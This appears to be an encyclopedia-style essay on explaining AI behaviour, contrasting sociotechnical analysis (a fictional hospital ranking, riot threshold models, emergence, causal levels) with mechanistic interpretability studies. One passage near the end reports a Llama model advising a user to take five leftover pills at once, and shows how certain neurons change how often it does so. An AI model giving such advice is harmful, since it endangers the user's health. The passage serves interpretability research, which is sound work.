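# Sociotechnical systems analysis and reductionist explanation of AI behaviour

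## What it means to explain what an AI does

When an artificial intelligence (AI) does something surprising or harmful, investigators can look for the cause in the trained network that produced the output or in the people, software and rules around it. Studying the network leads to a reductionist explanation, which accounts for a whole by the properties and arrangement of its parts. Studying the surroundings leads to a sociotechnical explanation, which accounts for a result by how people, technologies and rules interact. The term "sociotechnical" goes back to research on British coal mines after the Second World War. Researchers disagree about how the two kinds of explanation fit together, and the disagreement is relevant to which faults developers can repair and whom courts hold liable.

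### One ranking, two answers

Suppose a hospital has 200 places in a programme of extra care, in which a nurse phones every week and appointments come quickly. To fill the places, the hospital buys software that gives each of its 10,000 patients a score for medical need and lists them from highest to lowest. A doctor notices that a patient with diabetes, heart failure and failing kidneys stands at number 1,900, below people who are plainly less ill. Other doctors find more such patients. Why did the software rank them so low? (The case is fictional, though Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Beyond Model Interpretability*, discuss a real American algorithm much like it.)

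An engineer answers by examining the model. A model is a trained neural network taken by itself, consisting of its architecture (the layout of its calculations) and its weights (the numbers set by training). The engineer finds that the score depends most on what each patient's care cost last year. When the engineer raises that figure in the patient's record and leaves the diagnoses unchanged, the patient climbs to 150th. Deeper in the network, the engineer finds a group of units whose activity tracks past spending. When those units are switched off, the spending figure hardly affects the score.

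A colleague who studies organisations gives a different answer. The supplier trained the model to predict next year's costs because the hospital had complete billing records and no good measure of illness. The hospital's contract with its insurer rewards lower spending, so a list of expensive patients suited the managers. The overlooked patient lives two bus rides from the clinic, misses appointments and so has small bills. Doctors may move a patient up the list, but they must submit a written case and get a senior signature, and in a busy week hardly any do.

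Both answers are true, but they differ in their level of explanation, the scale at which they describe causes, such as a neuron, a model, a group of staff or a whole organisation. Some facts are visible at one level but not at another. Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel, in which a teacher decides beforehand that a class will receive one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs. Mary gets the A because her exam was the best and the grading rule allowed only one. Her exam was original and thoughtful, but that doesn't explain the grade, because several students could have written an exam like that. The hospital's list works the same way. A patient at number 201 misses out because of 200 other people's scores and a budget decision, and studying how the network handles that patient's record would not reveal the cutoff of 200.

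If the programme runs for several years, it may also acquire an emergent property, one that depends on how the parts of a whole interact and that no part has alone. Patients with low ranks get no extra care, keep missing appointments and keep producing small bills. When the supplier retrains the model on the newer records, it ranks these patients even lower because of those bills. The widening gap comes from the loop of ranking, care, billing and retraining. The model alone, with its weights fixed, would always give the same record the same score. It is harder to test whether a property is emergent, and there is more than one view on how to do it.

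### From a model to an agent

The doctors use an AI system, and the model is only one part of it. In *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) screened 896 academic records and searched the documents of regulators and standards bodies, and found that many of them did not clearly distinguish "model" from "system". They propose that a model consists of trained parameters and their architecture, and that an AI system consists of one or more models, an interface for inputs and outputs, and the configuration that connects everything. In the hospital, the scoring network is the model, and the AI system also includes the link to the patient records and the ranked list on the screen.

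Much of the current argument concerns language models, which process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, passes the lists through many layers of arithmetic using its weights, and calculates a probability for every possible next token. Ordinary software then picks one token, usually with some randomness, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating this a few hundred times to produce a page of writing.

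Developers start with random weights and feed the network enormous amounts of text. After each batch, a training program adjusts the weights slightly to raise the probability the network gives to the token that actually came next. Later rounds of training reward answers that people or automatic checks rate well. Nobody writes down the rules that the finished network follows. As Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) write in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, "we specify how models learn, but not what they learn".

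Under Sun and colleagues' test, the model includes the weights but not the user's text, the setting that controls randomness, or the activations, which are temporary intermediate numbers computed while the network runs. Researchers who study a model's internals spend much of their time on activations, which exist only when somebody has supplied an input. So even an explanation based on those internals usually explains how the model processes a particular text.

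A language model by itself can only produce probabilities for tokens. Developers make it part of an AI agent by building a loop around it, so that the whole system can take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. Suppose the hospital adds an agent that reads the ranked list and books appointments. The model writes a line in an agreed format requesting a search of the clinic's calendar. Ordinary software recognises the line, runs the search and pastes the result into the text, and the model continues from there, perhaps with a request to book Tuesday at ten. Developers often add a memory store or a planning module. Sun and colleagues therefore attribute the capacity to act to the system rather than the model. The European Commission notes that the EU's AI Act does not define "agent", but that its rules for models and systems cover agents anyway. If the agent books the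 wrong patient, the fault may lie in the model's weights, but it may equally lie in the instructions, an out-of-date calendar or the permissions the hospital granted.

### Two meanings of "black box"

People often call neural networks black boxes, and the phrase has two meanings that are easy to confuse.

For engineers, a black box is something known only by what goes in and what comes out. The term comes from cybernetics, the mid-twentieth-century study of control and communication in machines and living things. *Building the Observer into the System* (2014) sets out the classical definition, in which observers can send signals to the box, watch the response and form hypotheses, but have no access to the inside. By this definition, a language model is a black box to a customer who uses it over the internet, but not to the company that runs it, whose engineers can read and alter every number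 inside. The engineers still do not understand what those billions of numbers do together.

In *Solving the Black Box Problem*, Zednik (2019) treats opacity as relative to a person. Following the philosopher Paul Humphreys, Zednik calls a system opaque to someone who does not know all the elements that matter for explaining it, and which elements matter depends on that person's job. For software that assesses loan applications, a bank teller needs to know what format to use for a date of birth, an engineer needs to know which internal variables carry an input through to the output, and a regulator needs to know whether a foreign birthplace raises the risk score. Zednik argues that for several of these people, making the system transparent means "looking out" at the environment in which it learned and works, and hardly requires looking inside.

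In studies of science and technology, a black box is something so settled that nobody asks how it was made. The French sociologist Bruno Latour called the process blackboxing. Once a machine runs well or a fact is accepted, people have no reason to look inside, so they attend only to its inputs and outputs and forget the work and disputes that went into it. Engineers use "black box" differently, for a system whose inner workings people cannot see or follow.

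The hospital has both kinds of black box. One is the network, and the other is the label "medical need" at the top of the list. Someone decided to use predicted cost as the measure of need, and a few years later the staff call the number the need score. An engineer could trace every calculation in the network and confirm that it predicts cost very well without examining that decision, which a historian could reconstruct from the minutes of meetings without reading the network's weights.

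Some scholars would rather drop the phrase "black box". *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic* (2024) traces its popularity in the humanities to cybernetics and argues that AI models are historical objects, not black boxes. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) finds that people use the metaphor both to admit ignorance and to make a political complaint that opacity blocks public scrutiny. It objects that the metaphor presents algorithms as independent of people. The objection has some force in the hospital case, where talk of a black box would lead people to examine the network and overlook the decision about cost.

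### What an explanation is for

People want an explanation of the low rankings to do at least four things: identify causes, predict what will happen in new circumstances, guide intervention and help assign responsibility.

Correlation alone doesn't show what causes a behaviour. Mechanistic interpretability is research that explains a model's behaviour by the causal steps inside its network, and Barez and colleagues limit the term to work that both examines the internals and intervenes on them. Researchers switch off or replace a component and see whether the behaviour changes, as the engineer did with the units that track spending. Causes outside the model can be tested in the same way. For example, the hospital could drop the signature rule in half its clinics and count how many overlooked patients the doctors then move up.

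Knowing how a model works inside helps most with prediction when conditions change. Barez and colleagues point out that two models can give identical answers on a test while one relies on sound features and the other on a brittle shortcut. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a network trained to tell enemy tanks from friendly ones. The photographs of friendly tanks all came from a sunny day and those of enemy tanks from a cloudy one, and the network learned to recognize the weather instead. Checking which parts of the image drove its answers would have given warning of the failure, although the shortcut was there to learn because of how someone took the photographs. But knowing the internals would not help predict how many of the hospital's overlooked patients end up with a nurse, since that depends on how often doctors overrule the list.

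People can intervene at a different level from the one where a problem began. Smart and Kasirzadeh imagine a hiring model that marks down candidates with career gaps, including many women who took time out to raise children. Their possible remedies include changing the model by capping the credit it gives for continuous experience or by adding training examples of successful executives with gaps. They also suggest a company rule that would leave the model as it is but require a person to review anyone the model ranks low mainly because of a gap.

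Responsibility can also depend on the level of explanation. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a chatbot app that ran on another company's language model, of producing obscene materials for profit. As Sun and colleagues recount the case, the developers argued that the ability to write sexual text was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court blamed them for what they had built around the model: altered system prompts (standing instructions sent with every conversation), the safety settings and the design of the interaction. Both sides could be right about causes, since the text depended on the model's ability but would not have appeared routinely and at scale without the developers' choices.

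An explanation at one level does not refute an explanation at another. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) applies this point to agency, arguing that an algorithmic description of an AI system does not make a description in terms of goals incorrect, just as facts about neurons do not refute an account of a person's reasons. A model's internals can also be explained at different levels. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Chalmers (2025) separates research on a network's algorithms from research on what its internal states represent. He argues that even a list of active concepts is not enough, because a network in which "kill" and "humans" are both active might represent an order to kill humans or an order not to. Chalmers wants interpretability to recover something like beliefs and goals, which he thinks could lead to a scientific explanation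 of AI comparable to the one psychology seeks for people.

### Replace, complement or add context

People disagree about whether sociotechnical analysis should replace explanations based on a model's internals, should complement them, or adds only context.

Chen and Metcalf, in *A Sociotechnical Approach to AI Policy*, a brief for the nonprofit research institute Data & Society, present sociotechnical analysis as "a complement to technical analysis". On their account, technical analysis tests whether the code works, runs reliably under laboratory conditions and meets the specification, while sociotechnical analysis examines how the technology performs once people use it. One of their cases is SepsisWatch, a machine learning program that helps staff at Duke University Hospital catch sepsis, an often deadly condition that is hard to diagnose. Its designers had planned around the authority of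 physicians, but nurses and technicians ended up doing most of the work of operating the program and interpreting its results. Researchers credited part of the program's success to the way staff repaired the disruptions it caused, which they could not have discovered by examining the model alone.

The brief also makes the stronger claim that one cannot understand the social without the technical or the technical without the social. Taken literally, this would make every purely technical explanation incomplete, even of a laboratory result, and "complement" would be too weak a word. Chen and Metcalf concede in a footnote that scholars of science and technology would call laboratory systems sociotechnical too, but they defend their distinction between the laboratory and deployment as useful for policy. Smart and Kasirzadeh also want both kinds of explanation, though they suspect that in some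 socially important uses the main constraints on a model's behaviour lie outside the model.

Fewer of these writers defend replacement outright. Chen and Metcalf cite Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, who wrote in *Science* in 2023 that only a sociotechnical approach can truly limit the dangers of advanced AI, but that claim is about safety and does not rule out research on internals. *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2026) argues that an explanatory model can never correspond perfectly to the network it explains, and urges researchers to think "outside the box", but adds that the limits of interpretability are no reason for stagnation. A fuller argument for replacement could start from the hospital case, where any accurate model trained to predict cost would rank the overlooked patient low, whatever happened inside it. If most harms were like that, the details of the internals would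 make little difference. The tank story supports studying internals, because the harm there depends on which of several possible rules the network learned. Barez and colleagues add cases where they think examining internals is the only option, such as showing that a model lacks a dangerous ability, since tests of behaviour can reveal an ability but cannot prove its absence.

Someone who thinks that sociotechnical analysis adds only context can reply that the patient's score is calculated from the patient's record and the weights, so incentives and history can affect it only through those two, and the hospital's contract with its insurer is background. This seems right about the score, but it doesn't fully explain why a very ill patient got no nurse. That also depended on the limit of 200 places, the signature rule and a doctor who had no time to fill in the form.

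## When a whole can be explained from its parts

The widening gap between the hospital's patients may be an emergent property, but that alone doesn't rule out a reductionist explanation. Philosophers and social scientists have developed several tests for when knowledge of the parts is enough to explain the whole. These tests are easiest to follow in an invented case where everything about the parts is known.

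### A hundred people in a square

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, the sociologist Mark Granovetter (1978) asked what happens when people decide whether to join a riot or a strike by watching how many others have joined. Each person in the model has a threshold, which is the number of people who must already be taking part before that person will. Someone with a threshold of 0 will join even if nobody else has. The threshold depends on what the person expects to gain and lose by joining. For example, the risk of arrest falls as a riot grows, so a cautious person waits until more people have joined.

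Suppose 100 people stand in a square, and each has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before they join in. The thresholds run 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, the person with threshold 1 joins, then the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 is replaced by someone with threshold 2, the window still gets broken, but nobody joins because everyone else is waiting for at least two rioters. Granovetter remarks that newspapers would describe the first crowd as radicals and the second as respectable people watching a lone troublemaker.

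The average threshold is 49.5 in the first crowd and 49.51 in the second. It could even be exactly the same in both, if someone with threshold 98 also took the place of the person with threshold 99, and there would still be only one rioter. So the average cannot predict the outcome. The full list of thresholds can. Let r(t) be the share of the crowd that is rioting at step t, and let F(x) be the share whose threshold is x or lower. At the next step the rioters will be exactly those people whose thresholds the present riot has reached, so

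r(t + 1) = F(r(t)).

The riot stops growing at the first point where F(r) = r. In the original crowd, F(0%) is 1%, F(1%) is 2%, and so on up to 100%. In the altered crowd, F(1%) is still 1%, so the riot stops growing there.

Sudden jumps also occur with less artificial lists. Granovetter took 100 people whose thresholds followed a bell curve with an average of 25, and varied only the spread. The final number of rioters rose gradually to six as the standard deviation increased to about 12.2, then jumped to nearly 100 just beyond that point. The outcome also depends on who happens to be in the crowd. If the thresholds from 0 to 99 are equally common in a city and crowds of 100 gather at random, slightly more than half of the crowds will produce one rioter or none, because they lack an instigator or a first follower. Two cities with identical populations could therefore have quite different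 histories of rioting.

Real people are less consistent than the model assumes. Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found that adding a little randomness to individual behaviour makes the model's result less sensitive to small changes in the crowd, and so easier to predict. The drop from 100 rioters to one shows what can happen, but it would be a poor forecast for a real crowd.

### Sums and organisation

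In *Aggregativity* (1997), the philosopher William Wimsatt sets out four conditions for a whole to be nothing more than the sum of its parts. A property that fails any of them depends to some extent on how the parts are organised. Wimsatt calls such a property emergent, and holds that most scientists use the word this way. An emergent property in this sense can still have a complete reductionist explanation. The table applies the conditions to two properties of the original crowd.

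| Condition for a mere aggregate | The crowd's total weight | Whether the crowd riots |
|---|---|---|
| Rearranging the parts, or exchanging them for relevantly similar ones, makes no difference | Met: people weigh the same wherever they stand | Met if everyone sees everyone else; not met if friends count for more than strangers |
| Adding or removing parts changes the property only in amount | Met: each person who leaves subtracts one body weight | Not met: if the instigator leaves, there is no riot |
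| Dividing the whole and recombining the pieces makes no difference | Met: the two halves add up to the total | Not met: the two halves may stay quiet where the whole would riot |
| The parts neither help nor hinder one another | Met: nobody grows heavier in company | Not met: each new rioter brings in the next |

For the third condition, suppose the police move everyone with an even threshold to one square and everyone with an odd threshold to another. In the first square the instigator riots alone, because the next person will join only after two others have. In the second square nobody starts. The two squares have one rioter between them, while the undivided crowd had 100.

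The first condition is less clear-cut. In the simple model, it makes no difference who stands where. Granovetter then let friends count double. A person with a threshold of 50% who sees 48 rioters among 100 people would stay out. But if that person has 20 friends in the crowd and 15 of them are rioting, the rioters count as 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. When friends count double, swapping two people's places in the friendship network can change the outcome.

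A property can thus meet some conditions and fail others, and it can meet them for one way of dividing up a system but not another. Wimsatt (2006), in *Aggregate, composed, and evolved systems*, warns that people easily overestimate how additive a system is, by approximating or by extending a result beyond the conditions in which it held. For example, a hospital manager might see that ten extra patients cost ten times as much as one and conclude that the cost of the care programme is a simple sum. It will appear to be one until the clinic runs out of appointments and patients begin to displace each other.

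### Taking a system apart

Many organised systems can still be explained by studying their parts separately. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, the economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon (1962) explained when this works, using the example of a perfectly insulated building. Thick walls separate its rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. Suppose one room has two equal cubicles at 30 and 10 degrees, and the room next door has two at 16 and 8. After a few hours, heat has crossed the partitions and the rooms are at about 20 and 12 degrees. The whole building takes days to settle at 16.

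Simon calls such a system nearly decomposable because the links between its subsystems are much weaker than the links within them, but not negligible. A table of the rates at which heat flows between every pair of cubicles can be arranged so that all the large numbers fall into square blocks along the diagonal, one for each room, with numbers close to zero everywhere else. Over a short period, each subsystem therefore behaves almost independently of the others. Over a long period, it depends on them only in an aggregate way, so one thermometer per room is enough to follow the whole building.

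Simon thought nearly decomposable systems were common because they are the most likely to form. In his parable, two watchmakers build watches of 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by telephone calls. One assembles stable units of ten parts, then combines those units by tens. The other's unfinished watch falls apart at every call. If the chance of an interruption is one in a hundred for each part added, the second watchmaker needs about 4,000 times as long per watch. In organisations, Simon argued, the boundaries between departments limit interaction as thick walls do. Someone studying the hospital's billing office can usually ignore what nurses say to each other and look only at the records that reach the office.

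*Discovering Complexity*, by William Bechtel and Robert Richardson, describes two steps by which scientists take advantage of such a structure. Decomposition divides what a system does into simpler tasks, and localisation assigns each task to a particular part. The engineer at the hospital did both by treating "keeping track of past spending" as a separate task and finding the units in the network that perform it. These strategies fail when the tasks overlap, when many parts share one task, or when a part behaves differently inside the system than it does alone. Even then, they can lead to a better explanation. In 1897 the chemist Eduard Buchner showed that juice pressed from yeast ferments sugar without living cells, and he attributed this to a single substance, "zymase". Later chemists, partly by looking for zymase, found that about a dozen enzymes do this in sequence.

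Both strategies work perfectly for the crowd's weight, because each person contributes a fixed share of it, but they work badly for the riot. An investigator who looks for the responsible person by removing people one at a time will find that the riot always stops at the missing person's threshold, so almost everybody counts as responsible. Without the person at 57, for example, there are 57 rioters. The riot is also not nearly decomposable, because everyone in the square responds to everyone else. Simon admitted that very few conceivable systems are nearly decomposable, and that the others may largely escape human understanding. Even the economy is only partly so, since consumer spending has strong links to most industries.

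Weak links between subsystems do not guarantee that the whole can be explained from its parts either. Granovetter cites an analysis of the 1965 Watts riot in Los Angeles that counted more than 1,850 separate incidents over five days. Each street corner might settle down by itself, with only a few people walking from one to another, much as a little heat leaks between rooms. But if one person with a threshold of 1 walks to a corner where an instigator stands alone, that person could set off everyone there. The outcome depends on which people cross, and the total number crossing does not show this. A blog post, *Simon on complexity* (2013), identifies such non-linearity, where a small cause has a disproportionately large effect, as a problem for near-decomposability that Simon's 1962 paper did not consider.

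### Weak and strong emergence

A riot that cannot easily be decomposed still follows from facts about the people in it. For such cases, the philosopher Mark Bedau (1997), in *Weak Emergence*, defines a property of a whole as weakly emergent if it can be derived from the parts, the rules of their interaction and outside conditions, but only by simulation, which means working through the interactions step by step. A strongly emergent property also depends on the parts, but it has causal powers of its own that no arrangement of the parts accounts for. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* adds a much looser third notion, nominal emergence, which covers any property that a whole can have and its parts cannot. The shape of a circle is an example, since the points that make it up have no shape.

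Bedau's main illustration is the Game of Life, a grid of cells that are each alive or dead. A living cell survives to the next step if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. The only known way to find out what happens to the R pentomino, a five-cell pattern, is to run the game. The pattern throws off debris in all directions for 1,103 steps and then stops growing. Under a different rule, by which a cell comes to life if any neighbour is alive and then never dies, anyone can work out the state of the grid after a million steps without running the game, because each living cell becomes the centre of an expanding square. Both grids consist entirely of cells following a rule, but only the first has weakly emergent properties.

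The definition depends on which derivations exist, whether or not anyone has discovered them. Even a calculator of unlimited speed would have to go through every step of a weakly emergent process. Any short cut therefore rules out weak emergence, and the simple version of the riot has one, the equation F(r) = r. Someone with the list of thresholds can put it in order and look for the first gap, without following the riot from person to person. So on a strict reading of Bedau, the simple riot is not weakly emergent, even though it fails three of Wimsatt's four conditions.

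The version with friendships is a better candidate for weak emergence. Granovetter reports that repeated attempts to derive the range of outcomes mathematically produced only unmanageable expressions. A colleague then wrote a program that generated many friendship networks and simulated the riot in each. The altered crowd, which produced one rioter when everyone was a stranger, rarely produced more than five or ten. The original crowd was far less stable. It produced 100 rioters without friendships, but with them the most common result was one rioter for most of the settings tried. The failed derivations do not prove that no shortcut exists, and Bedau accepts that weak emergence comes in degrees.

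Nora Berenstain, in *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, objects that the lack of a short cut is not enough for weak emergence. The large-scale result must also be compressible, meaning that a description much shorter than a full record can capture it. The objection has some appeal, because few people would call a patternless list of the paving stones rioters will dislodge an emergent property of the crowd, even though it may take a simulation to produce that list.

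Strong emergence would be a barrier to reductionist explanation. If riots were strongly emergent, a complete account of every person in the square and how they affect one another would still leave the riot unexplained. Nothing about the riot requires strong emergence, though. Bedau calls strongly emergent powers "uncomfortably like magic" and notes that their defenders kept citing the same few papers by Michael Polanyi and Roger Sperry, which were by then about 25 years old. Bedau leaves open whether consciousness might be strongly emergent, but sees no sign that the idea plays a part in current science.

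A weakly emergent whole can be reducible to its parts in principle without the reduction being a useful explanation. Simon wrote that in a complex system "an in-principle reductionist may be at the same time a pragmatic holist". He was thinking chiefly of how difficult the calculation is, but a reduction can be a poor explanation even after someone has done the calculation. In one of Bedau's examples, a transport strike causes a traffic jam and everyone in an office arrives late. A complete history of every car on the road would account for every late arrival, but it would obscure the fact that people would have been late even with entirely different cars on the road, because the strike had pushed traffic above the density at which it jams.

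### Finding the level that makes the difference

The traffic jam suggests a test for choosing a level of explanation, based on what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. James Woodward built a general theory of causation on this idea. Roughly, one thing causes another if intervening on the first would change the second. In Stephen Yablo's best-known example, a pigeon that has learned to peck at anything red sees a scarlet triangle and pecks. The scarlet colour was enough to make it peck, but crimson would have worked just as well, so it is better to say that the pigeon pecked because the triangle was red. Yablo says that a cause should be proportional to its effect, with enough detail to bring the effect about and little that is superfluous. Christian List and Peter Menzies later divided the test into two parts, requiring that the effect would occur if the cause were present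 and would not occur if it were absent.

The average threshold fails this test as an explanation of the riot because crowds with the same average can behave quite differently. The complete list of thresholds fails because it includes details that make no difference. If the threshold of 57 were lowered to 50, for example, all 100 people would still riot. The feature that makes the difference is more specific than the average but less specific than the list: at every stage until everyone has joined, the riot has reached the thresholds of more people than are already rioting. Every list with this feature leads to a riot of 100, and no other list does. It is a property of the crowd that no single person has, and anybody with the list can check for it.

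List and Spiekermann (2013), in *Methodological Individualism and Holism in Political Science*, use similar reasoning to reconcile political scientists who explain events through individuals with those who explain them through states, institutions or cultures. They accept that political events result from what individuals think and do. But they argue that if a social regularity would survive changes in the individuals who produce it, the explanation has to refer to the higher level. Otherwise, they consider an explanation in terms of individuals appropriate.

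In Granovetter's model, whether an explanation needs details about individuals depends on the crowd. With an average threshold of 25 and a standard deviation of 20, about ten people riot without waiting for anyone, and nearly everyone else follows. Replacing a few people would change very little, so the explanation should cite the spread of thresholds. In the crowd where only one person rioted, the explanation has to mention that nobody had a threshold of 1.

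The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodological Holism in the Social Sciences* uses "holism" for both the view that social-level explanations are indispensable and the view that they do not always need a foundation in facts about individuals. List and Spiekermann's argument supports the first view more than the second, because finding out whether a regularity would survive a change of individuals usually requires knowing something about how individuals respond.

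By the same test, the choice to predict cost made the difference to the overlooked patient's rank, and the model's particular weights did not. The rule inside the network that sorted tanks by the weather did make a difference to how it sorted them.

### Are higher-level causes redundant?

The philosopher Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument is the best-known argument against higher-level causes. Kim aimed it at the idea that mental states are distinct from brain states and yet cause things to happen, but it seems to apply to contracts and institutions as well. Take the claim that the insurer's contract kept the sick patient off the list. The contract had all its effects through ink, brains, keyboards and computer memory. If every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause, then those physical states were enough to produce the list. An event does not normally have two separate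 sufficient causes, though a death can if two assassins happen to fire at the same moment. The contract, considered as something over and above those physical states, therefore contributed nothing. This supports the previous section's objection that incentives are mere background to a score computed from a record and weights.

Bedau replies that the higher-level cause does not compete with the lower-level causes, because it consists of them. A wave that knocks down a sandcastle displaces each grain of sand through its water molecules, so the wave is not an additional cause. Kim also worried that a whole that acts on its own parts would alter the conditions that produce it. Bedau answers that the influence takes time. In the hospital, this year's ranking can affect the weights only at the next retraining, so nothing has to cause itself at any moment.

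Kim's own position is also milder than the argument suggests. He accepted that the way parts are put together can give a whole properties with real causal powers. A table that weighs ten kilograms, for example, can do things that none of its particles can do. A hospital's approval procedure looks much more like the table's weight than like a mind that exists independently of the brain.

Another reply denies that a sufficient physical state must be the cause. If a cause has to make a difference to its effect, a physical state can be sufficient for an effect without causing it, just as the triangle's being scarlet was sufficient for the peck but too specific to be its cause. List and Menzies concluded that a higher-level cause can even exclude the exact physical state as a cause. This happens when the effect would still have occurred if the physical details had been different.

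Other critics, including Ned Block, ask where the argument would stop. If the physical parts of a thing always take over its causal role, then neurons lose theirs to molecules, and molecules to particles, perhaps without end. The same reasoning would undermine the engineer's finding about the units that track spending, since those units are patterns in the electrical states of a chip. Anyone who uses the exclusion argument to reject sociotechnical explanations therefore has to reject explanations from inside the network too.

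A defender of Kim can still maintain that making a difference is distinct from producing an effect, and that only the lowest level produces anything. Philosophers have not settled that question. But a hospital deciding whether to renegotiate its contract or retrain its network needs to know which change would get the sick patient a nurse, and it can learn that from an account of difference-making.

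### What a sociotechnical claim has to show

When engineers call safety an emergent property, or researchers follow a cascade of behaviour through a group of AI agents, they need only weak emergence, not a whole that is independent of its parts. The simple riot suggests that they sometimes need even less, since its outcome depends on how people's thresholds fit together but can still be calculated by a short cut. The claim must also pass the difference-making test at the level of the arrangement. If the signature rule keeps sick patients out of the programme, more of them should get in when the hospital drops the rule and leaves the network alone, and they should stay out when it keeps the rule and installs a different network of the same kind. If they get in with the second network, the cause was in the first network's weights.

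## Explaining an AI from inside the model

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability have a fairly settled routine for finding the cause of a behaviour when it lies in a network's weights. They choose a behaviour narrow enough to measure, such as how a model completes one kind of sentence, and search the network for parts that seem to contribute to it. They predict what altering those parts should do if the parts work as they appear to, then alter them while the model is running to test the prediction. If it holds, they try the same alteration on new inputs.

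The search is difficult because it isn't obvious what the parts are. Each neuron in a network produces one number per token, called its activation, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons, so each concept is spread over many neurons. Researchers therefore often train a second network to redescribe the activations in terms of features, which are patterns of activity that more often match something a person can name, such as Texas. A circuit is a set of neurons or features, together with the connections between them, that produces a particular behaviour.

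Researchers can measure how much of a behaviour a circuit accounts for. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used phrases such as "The parents", which should continue with "are" and not "is". Let m be the score the model gives to the right verb minus the score it gives to the wrong one. The researchers let the circuit run normally, hold every other neuron at its average activation, and calculate

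faithfulness = (m(circuit) − m(none)) / (m(whole model) − m(none)),

where m(none) is the result with every neuron held at its average. A faithfulness of 1 means that the circuit alone does as well as the whole model. The researchers also do the reverse, holding the circuit at its average while everything else runs. That result should be 0, because nothing outside a complete circuit can do the job. In Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with more than 450,000 neurons of the relevant type, about 200 neurons came close to both ideal scores.

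### From Dallas to Austin

Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small language model from Anthropic, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". It might get there in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or training might have stored the answer to a similar sentence in its weights. Nobody can tell which by reading the answer, so Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) looked inside the model in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*.

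They used a method from a companion paper, *Circuit Tracing*, by Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025). It replaces part of the model with a trained stand-in, which for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features. For a given prompt, the researchers draw an attribution graph, a diagram in which the nodes are mostly active features and each arrow shows how strongly one feature raises or lowers another's activity. An arrow's strength is the activity of its starting feature multiplied by the weight of the connection. Even a short prompt can produce millions of arrows, so a program removes those that matter little to the answer. This typically cuts the number of nodes by a factor of ten and reduces the amount of behaviour explained by 20%.

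In the graph for the Dallas sentence, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to promote "Austin". The graph also had arrows straight from Dallas to Austin, so the model seemed to use a shortcut alongside the two steps.

The researchers then tested the two steps on the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened, the features for naming a capital hardly changed, and the model gave the capital of another state. When they replaced the Texas features with California features from a matching sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". A model that had only memorised a sentence about Dallas would be unlikely to give that answer, so this is good evidence that the model represents the state as an intermediate step.

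The graph is less reliable than the experiments because it describes the stand-in, not the original model. When Ameisen and colleagues tested their largest stand-in for a small 18-layer model, it picked the same next token as the original for only half of a set of prompts. For each prompt they study, the researchers add correction terms that make the two match exactly, but they can't interpret those terms. They also take as given the model's attention, which moves information from one token to another, so a graph shows what information moved but not why.

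Arora and colleagues repeated the Dallas example in a version of Llama 3.1 8B, using the model's own neurons instead of a stand-in. They multiplied each neuron's activation by the rate at which the combined score of the five most likely next tokens changed with that activation. For 257 neurons, the product was at least 0.5% of the combined score. The researchers chose 23 of these whose automatically written descriptions seemed particularly meaningful, and they fell into six groups much like those in Claude. For five of the groups, strengthening, weakening or reversing the group changed the model's top answer as expected. For example, the model named the capitals of other states when the Texas group was suppressed. Changing the sixth group, for "state", did not affect the top answer.

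For the last step of the routine, the researchers took 50 questions of the same form and varied a single neuron from the group that promotes capitals. In most of them, this alone made the model name the state instead of its capital.

The weak point is the choice of 23 neurons out of 257, since people who already have an explanation in mind may pick the neurons that fit it. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this step. Its software groups neurons by the input words that activate them and the outputs they promote, and language models label the groups. Switching off a group labelled "Dallas Texas" cut the probability of "Austin" from 96.5% to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Austin was still the most likely answer, which suggests that the model has other ways of reaching it. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) also reports useful automatic labels, but only for one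 model and fairly simple tasks, and its method of grouping features ignores where they are in the network.

The same software can help explain harmful behaviour. In one test, a user complains that the model keeps giving "ridiculous" advice, mentions five leftover pills and says there is no time to check. Llama sometimes tells the user to take all five at once. Without intervention, 28% of 50 replies gave harmful advice. Switching off 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this to 88%, though about a fifth of those replies were incoherent. Doubling the activity of 23 neurons that respond to "ridiculous" raised it to 90%, and switching them off lowered it to 12%. A developer reading only the replies would have had little reason to suspect that the insult had such a large effect.

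### What counts as a mechanistic explanation

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, set four conditions for an explanation of this kind. It must be model-level, accounting for the probabilities the network gives to possible next tokens and leaving out the software that uses them. It must be ontic, meaning that the things it mentions exist in the network and are not just a convenient way of thinking about it. It must be causal-mechanistic, following the process step by step from input to output. Citing a correlation or a purpose isn't enough, just as saying that the heart is for pumping blood does not explain how it pumps. Finally, it must be falsifiable. If Claude had still answered "Austin" after the researchers replaced Texas with California, that would have counted against the two-step explanation.

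The Dallas explanation meets the last of these conditions well but the causal-mechanistic one less well, because Ayonrinde and Jaburi want a chain without gaps and the graph leaves attention unexplained. They also want explanatory faithfulness, which means that an explanation matches the network's intermediate steps as well as its answers.

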